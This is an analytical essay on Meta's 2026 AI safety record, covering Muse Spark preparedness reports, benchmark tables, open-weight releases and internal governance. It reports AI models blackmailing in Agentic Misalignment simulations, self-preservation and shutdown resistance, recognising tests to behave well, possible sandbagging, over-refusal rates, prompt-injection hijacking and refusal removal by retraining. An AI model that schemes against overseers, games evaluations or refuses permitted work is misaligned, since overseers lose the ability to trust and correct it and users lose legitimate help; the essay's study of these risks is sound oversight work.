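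Meta did not repeat the practical hacking tests for Contemplating because this version was available only as a chatbot without the tools that such attacks need, and Meta had already tested ordinary Muse Spark with those tools. Meta also argued that Contemplating would offer no meaningful advantage for a given token budget. This argument is much weaker than the lack of tools, because Contemplating coordinates several agents that together use far more computing power than an ordinary reply, and a comparison at a fixed budget leaves out most of what is new about it.

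Muse Spark 1.1 came out on July 9 through a service that let developers connect it to their own tools. It solved 92.9% of the Cybench challenges, but its average on CyScenarioBench was only 0.5%, compared with 26.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 16.6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. On ExploitGym, another difficult test, it scored 0.8% against GPT-5.5's 14.8%. Meta could have used these scores to argue for another moderate rating. Instead it concluded that it could not rule out high risk. (A later passage in the same report is firmer, and has the unmitigated model demonstrating abilities at the high level.)

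This is modest evidence that Meta doesn't simply choose the most convenient rating. It is also consistent with Meta rating its models more candidly now that a high rating no longer carries the heading "Do not release". The rating required Meta to show that its safeguards reduced the risk, but it did not prevent the model's release.

### How version 1.1 compares

The table gives Meta's July figures, all percentages, for both versions of Muse Spark and three rivals. Higher scores are better on BioTIER and on MASK, which tests honesty under pressure, and lower scores are better on the last four tests. Cybench and CyScenarioBench measure ability, so a higher score means a more capable and potentially more dangerous model.

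| Test | Muse Spark | Muse Spark 1.1 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioTIER, refusals | 98.0 | 97.7 | 69.2 | 94.9 | 57.7 |
| Cybench, solved on one try | 65.4 | 92.9 | 100.0 | 95.0 | – |
| CyScenarioBench, solved on one try | 0.0 | 0.5 | 26.0 | 16.6 | – |
| MASK, honesty | 89.1 | 95.7 | 90.1 | 94.4 | 40.5 |
| StrongREJECT, attack success | 25.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 51.0 |
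| Agentic Misalignment | 47.7 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 52.6 |
| OR-Bench, false refusals | 8.0 | 4.8 | 6.7 | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| Harmless cyber requests, false refusals | 11.0 | 5.7 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 0.1 |

Muse Spark's attack success rate on StrongREJECT was 44.6% in the April report and 25.2% in the July report, although the model was the same. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate also fell, from 81.7% to 51.0%. Meta seems to have changed the test in a way that lowered every model's score, so the improvement should be measured from 25.2% rather than 44.6%. The drop from 25.2% to 0.5% is still very large.

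Gemini is also a rough control for the other rows. It scored 51.4% on Agentic Misalignment in April and 52.6% in July, so that test did not become easier, and Muse Spark's fall from 47.7% to 1.1% must come from a change in the model.

Meta made this improvement while also reducing false refusals, which fell by 40% on OR-Bench and by nearly half on cybersecurity questions. Muse Spark 1.1 still refuses harmless cybersecurity questions more often than its rivals, and about four times as often as GPT-5.5. But it resists malicious requests far better. On a set of private cybersecurity tests, attacks succeeded 2.8% of the time against Muse Spark 1.1 and between 31.6% and 42.5% of the time against the three rivals. These tests favor Meta because each company distinguishes legitimate security work from misuse differently. Meta had a similar advantage when it tested Llama Guard on its own data. But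 Muse Spark 1.1 also had a wide lead on Poly-Guard Bench, a public test, where attacks succeeded 6.9% of the time against it and at least 28.1% of the time against the others.

The first Muse Spark was also easier to hijack than its competitors. In AgentDojo's prompt-injection tests, 11.7% of attacks succeeded against it, compared with 2.0% for GPT-5.4 and 0.2% for Claude Opus 4.6. Meta published this in April and explained that most of the attacks assumed connections to a user's other software, which Muse Spark did not yet have. By July, when Meta offered such connections, the rate had fallen to 0.7%. A careful developer would measure, disclose and repair a weakness before exposing customers to it, but a careless one might have done the same, because businesses won't pay for an agent that any web page can take over.

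### The score just under the ceiling

The most awkward result in the April report is Muse Spark's 47.7% on Agentic Misalignment, the blackmail simulations. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored 0.0%. Meta's framework, dated April 7, the day before the model launched, gives 50% as an example ceiling.

Meta ran its tests before launch, so it probably knew the score when it set the ceiling, but this does not show that it fitted the ceiling to the model. Fifty is a round number that anyone might choose, and Muse Spark cleared the other limits by a wide margin, scoring 89.1% on MASK, for example, where the minimum was 40%. But two leading rivals had already scored zero, and a company that looked at their results first would be unlikely to have chosen 50%. A draft of the framework from before the tests could settle the question.

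The 2.3-point gap between the score and the ceiling was also too small to mean much, because simulations of this kind give somewhat different results each time. If the score is the share of runs that end in harmful behaviour, and the runs are independent, Meta would have needed about 1,800 runs to bring the 95% margin of error down to the size of that gap. With 200 runs, the margin of error would be about seven points either way. A rule with such a strict cutoff needs a larger sample or a stated allowance for error.

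The ceiling probably applied to Muse Spark. It takes effect only once a model is capable enough, for instance at hidden side tasks or two-hour software tasks. Meta found that Muse Spark struggled with hidden side tasks, but two-hour software tasks are easy for a leading model in 2026.

Meta concluded that behaviours such as self-preservation and resistance to shutdown "remain within acceptable thresholds but warrant monitoring". The immediate danger was probably small, because Muse Spark was then a chatbot and did not run anyone's email account. Still, a developer that took these simulations seriously would not have been satisfied with 47.7%. Meta reported 1.1% three months later, so it evidently did not remain satisfied with the earlier result.

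### When a model recognises a test

That later score would be more reassuring if the model could not tell a simulation from real work. Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, found that Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had observed in any model, often writing in its reasoning that it was probably being tested.

Evaluation awareness can make propensity tests, which measure what a model tends to do and not what it can do, almost worthless. Suppose that a model recognises a share *a* of the tests and always behaves well in those. If it misbehaves in a share *m* of all tests, its rate of misbehaviour when it does not suspect a test is

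$$u=\frac{m}{1-a}$$

Muse Spark 1.1's score of 1.1% is consistent with different true rates, depending on *a*. With invented values of *a*, the true rate would be 2.2% if the model recognised half the simulations, 11% if it recognised 90%, and 22% if it recognised 95%.

The bias can also go in the opposite direction. A model that takes a scenario for fiction may misbehave because nothing seems to be at stake. In that case, the 47.7% overstates how often Muse Spark would misbehave in a real office.

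Meta followed up on Apollo's finding by looking for effects on behaviour in 20 evaluations, and found evidence of them in three. According to Meta, none of the three concerned dangerous capabilities or affected the launch decision. They mainly involved outside tests with public materials that the model may have seen in training. On Meta's internal tests of dangerous capabilities, the model almost never mentioned that it was being tested. Meta also looked for sandbagging, or doing badly on purpose to appear less capable, and did not find enough evidence to conclude that it was happening.

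Most of this evidence depends on what the model writes in its reasoning, so the count would miss any case where the model recognised a test without writing about it. Meta also acknowledges in a footnote that it cannot rule out that a sufficiently sophisticated model would adjust its answers to make the whole evaluation look credible. That seems unlikely for Muse Spark, which was not very good at pursuing hidden aims, but it becomes more likely as models improve. Muse Spark scored 29.3% on a set of situational awareness tests from Google DeepMind, and version 1.1 scored 55.1%.

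This problem only slightly weakens the ratings for chemical, biological and cyber risk, because they rest mainly on what the model can do, and Meta rated it high where the results were worrying. It matters more for loss of control, where Meta's moderate rating depends on both limited ability and acceptable tendencies, because evaluation awareness weakens the evidence about tendencies. The improvement on Agentic Misalignment therefore has at least two possible explanations. Meta may have trained the model out of harmful behaviour, or the model may have become better at recognising a well-known test that Anthropic published in 2025. The same doubt applies to the zeros that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored.

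### What outsiders tested

Outside groups helped Meta with this work. For Contemplating, Deloitte, Faculty, Frontier Design and SecureBio advised Meta on biological and chemical risks. Before the first Muse Spark came out, an outside team of human testers found a handful of ways to break its rules, most of which Meta fixed in Meta AI before launch. Meta gave version 1.1 to a small group of external users before releasing it publicly. Apollo's involvement is the most persuasive example, because Meta put Apollo's embarrassing result in the opening summary of its own report.

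Meta also used PropensityBench before release, according to the University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta's New AI Model*. Researchers at the university built the benchmark with the data company Scale AI. It gives a model simulated tools, some of them dangerous, and tests whether the model will use the dangerous ones under pressure, such as a tight deadline. This is sensible to measure in a model that may later act on people's behalf, but Meta's scorecards do not include a PropensityBench result.

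Scale AI is only partly an outsider, since its founder, Alexandr Wang, is Meta's chief AI officer and Meta bought 49% of the company in 2025. FORTRESS, which Meta lists among its third-party tests, also comes from Scale. Muse Spark scored worse on it than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, so the connection did not get Meta a favorable result.

Meta ran most of the tests, chose which ones to report and judged whether the remaining risk was acceptable. Some readers will trust Meta less because it was accused of manipulating test results for a previous model, an accusation Fortune (2026) recalled when Meta released Muse Spark 1.1. In April 2025, a Meta executive had denied that the company trained its models on test questions. Self-testing is a problem even when a developer is entirely honest, because the developer can still stop testing once the results are good enough.

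Outsiders can check part of Meta's work. Since July, anyone with access to the developer service has been able to run public tests such as AgentDojo on Muse Spark 1.1. Researchers can also study the weights of Muse Spark Open, which PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies as version 1.2. Their results may not apply to the closed versions, because Muse Spark Open had extra safety training. Outsiders still cannot examine the private tests or the systems that monitor for suspicious accounts.

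The April and July reports still deserve more weight than CyberSecEval. Many of CyberSecEval's bad results applied to the whole industry, whereas the 47.7%, Apollo's finding and the high rate of successful hijacking reflected badly on a specific product that Meta was promoting. A careless company could have met its legal duty with a much shorter and more flattering report. On the scale used in the invented example, a likelihood ratio of perhaps 1.5 to 2 seems fair. It should be well below the 5 for withholding a valuable model, because no test result is known to have stopped a Muse release.

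### Reports that came after the models

Meta has not always kept its promise to publish a preparedness report with each frontier release. Its April 8 announcement listed the Muse Spark report among the work it was presenting that day, but the published report is dated April 28. Kahn's launch-day article already included the 98% refusal figure, so for almost three weeks the public had Meta's best number without the 47.7% figure or the methods behind either.

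The July report was on time. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026) covered that version, two numbered releases later, in early September, but no preparedness report for it is easy to find. Meta may not have needed a separate report if it judged that version 1.3 was not much more capable than its predecessors.

Meta does not have that excuse for Muse Wonder. *Muse Wonder* (Meta, 2026) introduced Muse Wonder and a second version, Muse Wonder Full, as the company's most capable models, and Meta made Muse Wonder available to developers the same day, October 12. *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (Pogorelec, 2026) summarised the model card. According to the article, Meta again could not rule out high chemical and biological risk without safeguards, and again rated the remaining risk as moderate or lower in all three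 domains. The article mentions no such finding for cybersecurity. It would be odd if Meta had none, since Muse Wonder is a stronger model than Muse Spark 1.1, so the article may have left it out.

Meta called Muse Wonder its most aligned model to date and said that a full report with more safety evaluations would be available soon. Three days later, it said nearly the same about Muse Spark Open, whose model card also came out before the full report. Meta said Muse Spark Open had met the release thresholds of its "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework", a new name that may mean April's limits no longer apply. The full report on Muse Wonder still did not seem to have appeared by early December. A new team's difficulty with its first report could explain the 20-day delay in April, but a delay of nearly eight weeks is harder to explain for a company that had already produced three reports.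 Developers were building agents on Meta's strongest model during those weeks.

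## Which models Meta opened and which it kept closed

No public record shows that a risk threshold has stopped Meta from releasing a model. The best candidate is Muse Spark, whose weights Meta kept private in April 2026, but Meta also had commercial reasons to do that, and it opened an improved version six months later. Meta promises preparedness reports only for models it releases, so a threshold may have stopped another model without outsiders knowing.

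| Released | Model | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Llama | For approved researchers, until someone leaked them |
| July 2023 | Llama 2 | Open, except for one size |
| April to December 2024 | Llama 3 to Llama 3.3 | Open |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 Scout and Maverick | Open |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark | Closed |
| July 2026 | Muse Spark 1.1 | Closed |
| August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | Open |
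| August 2026 | Muse Spark 1.2 | Closed at first, opened on October 15 |
| September 2026 | Muse Spark 1.3 | Closed |
| October 2026 | Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full | Closed |

### The Llama years

Meta had a business reason for opening Llama. In a 2024 letter quoted in TechRadar's *Mark Zuckerberg claims open-source is 'necessary for a positive AI future'*, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta needed the best technology without "locking into a competitor's closed ecosystem". He added that Meta did not make its money by selling access to models, so giving them away cost it no revenue. TIME reported that the strategy put financial pressure on Meta's competitors. It also reported that AI safety researchers warned that open models had already led to harms such as deepfakes and might later cause worse ones.

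Meta held back two models on safety grounds in this period. In June 2023 it declined to release Voicebox, a speech generator, because people might misuse it. In July it published Llama 2 in three sizes but kept back a fourth, with 34 billion parameters, because, according to the Llama 2 paper, its researchers had not had time to red-team it sufficiently. Neither decision was a large sacrifice for Meta. Voicebox was a research project without customers. Developers could use a larger or smaller Llama 2 instead, and about five weeks later Meta released a programming model built on the 34-billion-parameter one. Still, no law required either decision, and a thoroughly careless company would probably have released both models.

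In April 2025, Llama 4 became Meta's first major release after it published its framework. Meta does not appear to have published a framework rating for it. In a short section of the model card on critical risks, Meta described how it tested whether the models could help with chemical and biological weapons, but did not give the results. It also concluded that the models would not plausibly enable a catastrophic cyberattack. Meta had not promised a public assessment in the 2025 framework, so it broke no rule. The release was probably acceptable, since Llama 4 Maverick later scored much lower than Muse Spark on the Virology Capabilities Test. But outsiders had to trust that Meta had applied its thresholds.

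Meta also previewed a much larger Llama 4 model, Behemoth, but seems never to have released it. Press reports blamed disappointing performance, so Behemoth is not evidence of caution. In *Meta's Path To AI Relevance, According To Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth* (Kantrowitz, 2026), Bosworth says Meta put all its forward-looking research into Llama 3 and had too little left for Llama 4, which fell behind on reasoning and other techniques. That failure led Zuckerberg to rebuild the company's AI effort.

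### Why Muse Spark stayed closed

Zuckerberg signalled a change in July 2025, in a letter about giving everyone a "personal superintelligence". Bellan (2025), in *Zuckerberg signals Meta won’t open source all of its ‘superintelligence’ AI models*, quotes his warning that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source" because of new safety concerns. Fortune (2025) recalled that he had already said on a 2024 podcast that opening models might become unsafe if their abilities changed significantly. Neither statement was binding, but the podcast is better evidence than the letter that he was sincere, because Meta was then committed to open models and had little to gain from an excuse for closing them.

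Meta launched Muse Spark as a proprietary model. According to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026), Zuckerberg promised the same day that the Muse family would include new open models. In its preparedness report, Meta judged the risks acceptable for "deployment within Meta AI", its own chatbot, but that conclusion did not cover open weights.

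Five weeks later, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, gave his first interview about Muse Spark to the technology podcast Core Memory, in *Meta's AI Chief On AI Beef, New Models And Life With Zuck* (2026). According to second-hand accounts, he said Meta had not opened the model because it had triggered the company's safety checks. He presumably meant the threshold for chemical and biological risk, the only domain in which Meta had rated the model's risk as high before mitigation.

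Wang's explanation fits Meta's rules. Filters and monitoring work only while Meta runs the model, so the only safeguard left in the weights would be refusal training, which people can remove. A company that followed the April framework could hardly have opened Muse Spark in that state. If Wang's account is accurate, the framework prevented Meta from releasing the weights, although Meta still made the model available to its users.

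Outsiders cannot tell whether Meta would have opened Muse Spark if its rating had been moderate. An explanation given in May is also easier to give than a commitment made in advance. Meta could have announced in April that it would open the weights once it had safeguards that survive retraining, and published the tests it would use. Anyone could then have compared its later conduct with that promise.

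### Muse Glimmer and the edge of the framework

Meta made Muse Glimmer, the small model it opened on August 10, 2026, by distilling Muse Spark. In distillation, a small "student" model learns from a larger "teacher". Ordinary training rewards a model for predicting the next token of an existing text. A student can instead learn to match the probabilities that the teacher assigns to every possible next token, by minimising

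$$L=-\sum_{v}p_T(v)\,\log p_S(v)$$

where $p_T(v)$ is the teacher's probability for token *v* and $p_S(v)$ is the student's. Suppose a text begins "The patient has a fever and a". The teacher might give "cough" a probability of 60%, "rash" 25% and "headache" 10%. The text itself continues with only one of these words, but the student learns that all three are reasonable, and how reasonable each one is. Developers can also train a student on text the teacher has written, which requires no access to the teacher's weights. With either method, the student can pick up a lot of the teacher's ability while costing much less to run. It can pick up dangerous knowledge too.

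In the model card, Meta said that Glimmer does not count as frontier AI under its framework because it is "generally less capable than Muse Spark". Glimmer is almost certainly also below the framework's computing limit of 10^26 operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so a 30-billion-parameter model would have to train on about 560 trillion tokens to reach that limit. No developer is known to have used nearly that many.

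To decide whether a new model is capable enough to count as frontier AI, Meta compares it with all the models Meta has built, including closed ones. But the added danger of open weights depends on what people can already run without supervision. A student model is usually weaker than its teacher, so Meta could keep each flagship closed and release the weights of a series of increasingly strong students without any of them counting as frontier AI. Glimmer scored 37.0% on the Virology Capabilities Test, well above Maverick, which has about 13 times as many parameters. For open releases, it would be better to compare the new model with Meta's existing open models.

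Meta assessed Glimmer anyway, "as a matter of prudence", and rated it moderate or lower in all three risk domains. It tested only chemical and biological risk directly. It inferred the ratings for cyberattacks and loss of control from Glimmer being broadly weaker than the first Muse Spark, which had received the same ratings. That inference is reasonable for cyberattacks, where the danger comes mostly from what a model can do. It is less convincing for loss of control, because Muse Spark's rating there also depended on how it tends to behave, and a weaker model may behave worse.

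The table gives some of the biological and chemical scores, in percent. Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6 are open models of similar size from Google and Alibaba, and Kimi K3 is a larger open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. WMDP is a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help with weapons. ProtocolQA tests whether a model can find the fault in a laboratory procedure.

| Test | Muse Glimmer | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6 27B | Kimi K3 |
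|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 37.0 | 43.5 | 33.7 | 48.0 |
| WMDP, biology | 86.5 | 85.9 | 84.8 | 89.1 |
| WMDP, chemistry | 75.2 | 80.5 | 74.8 | 84.2 |
| ProtocolQA | 80.2 | 75.8 | 69.1 | 81.9 |

Meta argued that Glimmer was unlikely to enable new threats because it was about as capable as other models of its size and less capable than larger open ones. This is a good argument about the release's practical effect, since someone looking for help with a virus would do better with Kimi K3. But it is hard to reconcile with the April framework, in which Meta had stopped counting other companies' models among the tools people already have. The rating does not depend on the comparison alone, because Meta also ran its test of the bottlenecks that hold back real attackers, and the result was again moderate or lower.

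Meta promises to try giving a frontier model extra training in dangerous subjects before opening it, but its card for Glimmer does not mention such training. A user could do this training with little equipment. Hugging Face lists one data-centre graphics processor as the practical minimum for adjusting Glimmer with LoRA, a method that saves computing power by training a small set of added weights. Lermen and his colleagues used LoRA to remove the refusals from Llama 2.

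### The promised weights of Muse Spark 1.2

When Meta released Glimmer, it promised to open a version of Muse Spark 1.2 in the coming weeks, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). It kept the promise a little over nine weeks later, releasing Muse Spark Open on October 15.

Muse Spark Open was a much bigger step than Glimmer. It has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion of them for each token. Meta advertises that it runs on two Apple Mac Studio computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. At one byte per parameter, the weights would take up 816 gigabytes and just fit. A wealthy hobbyist can therefore run a recent version of Meta's main model at home, with nobody monitoring the requests.

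In July, Meta could not rule out that the previous version, Muse Spark 1.1, posed a high risk without mitigations. Meta's filters and account monitoring do not come with the weights, so the case for opening version 1.2 had to rest mainly on the model itself.

Meta relied on the extra safety training. It reported "strong safeguards across risk categories measured" but released the weights before the full evaluation report. Meta deserves some credit for assessing the model, since it could have argued, as with Glimmer, that the model was weaker than its newest ones and therefore outside the framework.

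Meta did not explain in the announcement how the model got from the July rating to an acceptable one. Muse Spark 1.2 might have been less dangerous than version 1.1 even without mitigations, but that would be surprising in a more advanced model. The new safety training might survive an attempt to remove it, which would be an important technical advance. Or Meta might have accepted the remaining risk for another reason, such as the strength of the open models already available.

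In a post published by PyTorch, a Meta team wrote that the training makes the model more robust against misuse "as a standalone model without system guardrails". That claim covers a person who downloads the model and asks it for help with a weapon, but not necessarily one who retrains the model first. In the same post, the team announced that developers could immediately retrain Muse Spark Open with TorchTitan, Meta's free training software, using either example answers or reinforcement learning. Most will do so for legitimate reasons, but the same tools can also weaken the model's refusals.

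Retraining a model of this size is harder than retraining Glimmer. At two bytes per parameter, the weights alone fill 21 graphics processors that have 80 gigabytes of memory each. A university or a small company could rent that many, but a lone amateur would struggle to. The difficulty probably reduces the number of people who could misuse the model, but the framework also covers highly skilled groups.

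### Commercial reasons for closing a model

If Meta chose which models to open based on safety, it should have kept the riskier ones closed until it had safeguards that worked without its servers. Muse Spark and Glimmer fit this pattern. Muse Spark Open fits only if its extra training provided such safeguards, because Meta's ratings worsened between April and July and it then opened the next version. Three other explanations for why Meta kept models closed don't depend on a risk threshold.

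The most obvious explanation for these choices is revenue. A company that wants to charge for access has reason to keep its newest models closed, sell them, and restrict commercial use of anything valuable that it opens. Meta has done all three. *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, noted that Meta was previewing paid developer access to Muse Spark and competing with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for business customers. By October, Meta was offering Muse Wonder to developers and reserving Muse Wonder Full for subscribers to its programming tool. Zuckerberg's 2024 argument that openness cost Meta no revenue no longer applied.

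The licences also fit the revenue explanation. Glimmer's licence lets businesses of any size use it freely, while Meta attached "limited commercial terms" to Muse Spark Open. A limit on commercial use can stop a rival from building a business on the model, but it does not deter a terrorist. The main evidence against the revenue explanation is that Meta let seven outside platforms, including Groq and Together AI, offer Muse Spark Open. Those platforms now compete with Meta's own service, though with a model that Meta had already replaced.

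A fear of copying would lead Meta to similar choices. Meta is spending enormous sums on its models, and a competitor with the weights of the best one could adapt it or use it to train other models. Meta itself plans to use Muse Wonder to develop specialised models for its assistant. Bosworth favours this approach, and told Kantrowitz that a company wants "a very expensive, exquisitely intelligent model" that it can distil into cheaper ones. But he also argued that the product matters more than the model, which weakens the case for secrecy.

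PyTorch describes Muse Spark Open as having the same base model as Muse Spark 1.3, which counts against fear of copying as the reason Meta kept 1.3 closed. Meta has in effect given competitors the foundation of the newer model and kept only the later stages of its training. The shared base also counts against safety as the reason. If that base were too dangerous to release, Meta should not have opened 1.2, because skilled users could add much of the missing ability themselves.

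Zuckerberg gave a simpler reason for the pause. Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands* quotes him as saying that Meta would resume some open releases "now that Meta Superintelligence Labs are up and running". This suggests that a new team was busy building its first models and had not yet opened them. That explains a delay but not why the newest models remain closed, and preparing weights for publication is a small job for a company that had done it for years. In this passage, Zuckerberg did not mention the safety checks Wang had reportedly cited in May.

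### Competition, policy and the return to open weights

Zuckerberg again made the case for opening models in *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay published the day Glimmer was released. He calls a balance of power "the foundation of safety" and rejects the idea that AI is so dangerous that only a few institutions should control it. On this view, keeping a model closed carries its own safety risk, because it concentrates power. The argument is serious, and many supporters of open software share it. But it would also favour opening Muse Wonder, and Meta has applied it only to smaller and older models.

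Chinese competition explains the timing better. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, describes the essay as an argument that American open models must challenge those of DeepSeek and Moonshot. Zuckerberg opposed restricting foreign models and asked the US government to remove hurdles for American ones. He also argued that Chinese developers have an advantage in training data. If competition was the motive, we would expect Meta to release open models strong enough to compete, present them as American, and pair them with requests to the government. It released Glimmer alongside the essay and introduced Muse Spark Open as the most capable American open-weight model.

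Nolan also suggests that Meta was trying to regain momentum after its models fell short of those from OpenAI and Anthropic. A company that trails its rivals gives up less by opening a model, because customers who want the best one will go elsewhere anyway. The timing also supports this. Muse Spark 1.2 was Meta's most advanced model on the market when the company promised to release its weights. By the time Meta did so, it had launched Muse Spark 1.3, which Wheatley (2026) covered in early September in *Meta says it has caught up with Anthropic and OpenAI*, and Muse Wonder, which came out three days before the weights.

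European law gives Meta a weaker motive to open its models. Constantin (2026) points out in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* that the EU's AI Act exempts truly free and open models from some documentation requirements. But a licence with commercial restrictions may not qualify, and the exemption does not cover models that the Act classes as posing a systemic risk, which include the largest ones. Constantin also reported that Meta had not said whether it would open Muse Wonder and had not decided whether to open Muse Spark 1.3. If Meta opens version 1.3 soon after a stronger model replaces it, the release will appear to follow a commercial schedule.

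A careful company might also consider Chinese models when deciding whether to open its own. Kimi K3 scored within two points of the first Muse Spark on the Virology Capabilities Test, so by August an open model already had about as much virology knowledge as the model Meta had kept closed in April. Opening another such model may have added little danger, but Meta would need to make that argument publicly.

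Commercial motives explain the sequence with fewer assumptions than safety does. They account for the closed flagships, the unrestricted licence for the small model and the limited one for the large model, and the release of Muse Spark 1.2 only after Meta had something better to sell. Safety could still have been a real constraint in April. Both motives favoured the same decision then, so we cannot tell from it which one Meta would have followed if they had conflicted.

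Meta's decision to keep Muse Spark closed is therefore weak evidence that it is careful. In the invented example, the likelihood ratio for withholding a model fell to 1.7 if a third of firms had commercial reasons to keep it closed. The share of firms with such reasons is surely higher for a new flagship, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally keep theirs closed. If it is 80%, the probability of withholding the model is 0.9 for a careful firm and 0.82 for a careless one, so the ratio is only 1.1.

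Opening Muse Spark 1.2 is slight evidence against Meta being a careful firm. Careful and careless firms might both have opened it, but a careful one would have been more likely to publish the full evaluation first, since the release can't be undone. A likelihood ratio of perhaps 0.8 seems fair. It should rise above 1 if Meta shows that the model's safety training withstands serious attempts to remove it.

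## Who decides on AI safety inside Meta

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, leads the laboratory that builds the Muse models and also approves their release. The argument against judging Meta's AI by its social media record depends on its AI safety work being separate from its social media work. The two are mostly separate among engineers and testers, but higher up they share a launch review, a board committee and a chief executive.

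### The people who build and test

The Llama Guard paper lists its researchers under GenAI, the product group that had built Llama 2, and Meta's security engineers worked on CyberSecEval. Specialists in preparedness, red teaming and alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs now assess the Muse models. Sheasha, a software engineer and vice president in the same labs, wrote the public account of the Muse assistant's safeguards, *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (2026).

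The reply is therefore roughly right about these people, whose work has little to do with Instagram. But they have always worked close to the people who build the models. This gives them early access to a model and a chance to fix it, but also means they answer to someone whose main job is to release it.

A reorganisation may explain why Llama Guard has had no new version since April 2025. Meta split up GenAI that May and gave the Llama work to a unit called AGI Foundations. In August Wang announced that Meta would dissolve that unit too and move its staff to other teams, according to techyes.pages.dev's *Meta ai superintelligence lab departures scale zuckerberg memo*, a copy of a Verge story. Meta's spokesman Andy Stone called the restructuring and a hiring pause "mundane". If Llama Guard was neglected because it no longer had a team responsible for it, the neglect is weaker evidence of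 how Meta views safeguards.

### From test results to approval

The April 2026 framework sets out the decision in four steps:

1. The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign a risk threshold, based on tests of the model without mitigations.
2. The director oversees the mitigations and the assessment of the remaining risk.
3. The research or product teams review that assessment, and specialists from other fields join them "as needed".
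4. The Chief AI Officer approves the model, or asks for more tests or stronger mitigations.

Meta is inconsistent about who gives final approval for a deployment. One passage allows either officer to approve it, while the section on accountability requires the Chief AI Officer's approval. Neither passage gives the director a veto. The Chief AI Officer supervises the director and must make sure the director has enough staff, money and computing power. To stop a release, the director would have to persuade the Chief AI Officer, who controls that budget and whose laboratory built the model.

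Meta has stronger safeguards for its privacy programme. Under its *Charter of the Audit & Privacy Committee* (2025), only a majority of that board committee can remove an employee responsible for the programme. The committee also approves the choice of an outside assessor, who meets directors each quarter without management present. Meta adopted these rules to comply with its $5 billion settlement with the Federal Trade Commission. The framework gives the Director of Alignment and Risk no similar protection, so in this respect the platform scandals left Meta's privacy staff better protected than its AI safety staff.

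### Where a worried employee can go

Employees who think Meta is breaking the framework will be able to report it anonymously and receive updates on what happens next. Meta was still developing this procedure in April. All reports will ultimately go to the internal governance function, the Chief AI Officer and the director.

This design works poorly in the most important case, when an employee believes that one of those two officers approved a dangerous model. Anonymity helps less than it seems to, because a report may contain details that only a few people know. California's law also requires an anonymous channel, at least for staff who work on the most serious risks, and regular summaries for a company's officers and directors. However, the company need not give those summaries to an officer whom the employee has accused. Meta's framework mentions no such exception.

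Another route is the audit and privacy committee, which oversees anonymous complaints about accounting, securities law and breaches of the employee code of conduct. A breach of the AI framework might count as a breach of the code, but the committee's charter does not mention the framework.

### What AI shares with Instagram

The framework relies on several checks outside the labs, which the table lists from the bottom of the company to the top.

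| Who | Role for a new frontier model | Also covers the social media products |
|---|---|---|
| Director of Alignment and Risk | Runs the assessment | No |
| Chief AI Officer | Approves deployment | No |
| Company launch review | Checks that teams have reduced risks before launch | Yes |
| Internal governance | Periodically reviews how teams manage risk | Yes |
| Board of directors | Oversees product compliance | Yes |
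| Chief executive | Chooses the other officers | Yes |

Meta's *Privacy & Product Compliance Committee Charter* (2024) already made one board committee responsible for content, young people's well-being and AI. That committee's successor, the audit and privacy committee, oversees "cybersecurity, generative AI, youth health and well being, and integrity". Mann (2026) lists the managers in charge of AI and of the social media apps together on one chart of senior staff under Zuckerberg.

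Shared checks can still be good ones. A reviewer who remembers Instagram's mistakes might be harder to fool, and company-wide reviewers have less reason to please Wang than his own staff do. But extra layers of review help only if the reviewers judge for themselves. Suppose each of three layers would catch 80% of dangerous releases on its own. Only 0.8% (0.2³) would get past all three if their mistakes were independent, but 20% would if the upper two relied on the labs' report. The 2024 charter entitled directors to rely on the information they received unless they knew it to be wrong. Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026) describes the board's oversight as drawing on reports from management, internal auditors and, where appropriate, outside advisers. The true figure for the board is therefore probably closer to 20% than to 0.8%.

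### Changes to the teams and reviews

Meta used to have a central Responsible AI team. Before the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, Meta (2023) told the British government that it continued to invest in the team's work on privacy, fairness, accountability and transparency. Weeks later, The Information reported that Meta had broken up the team, moving most members to GenAI and others to AI infrastructure. Meta said this would bring them closer to the products and that it would keep investing in responsible AI. The explanation is plausible, since a central ethics team can easily be ignored, and Meta announced Purple Llama within three weeks. But the team's members lost a manager whose job was separate from shipping the product.

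Meta changed its product launch review in 2025. That May, NPR reported, based on internal documents, that the company planned to automate up to 90% of its product risk assessments. People had previously reviewed most new features for harm to privacy or to users. Under the new system, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an instant decision, with conditions to meet before launch. Meta was also considering automating reviews in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. Meta responded that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle novel and complex ones.

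A frontier model should count as complex. The framework describes the launch review as mandatory, but its accountability section does not promise that a person will carry it out. That omission matters more because in October 2025 Meta cut jobs, more than 100 according to the New York Times, in the organisation that ran the reviews. Meta said the cuts reflected how mature the programme had become. In the same week Wang cut about 600 jobs from Superintelligence Labs, telling staff that a smaller team would need fewer conversations to reach a decision. That speeds up decisions, but staff may have used some of those conversations to raise doubts about a model with the people in charge.

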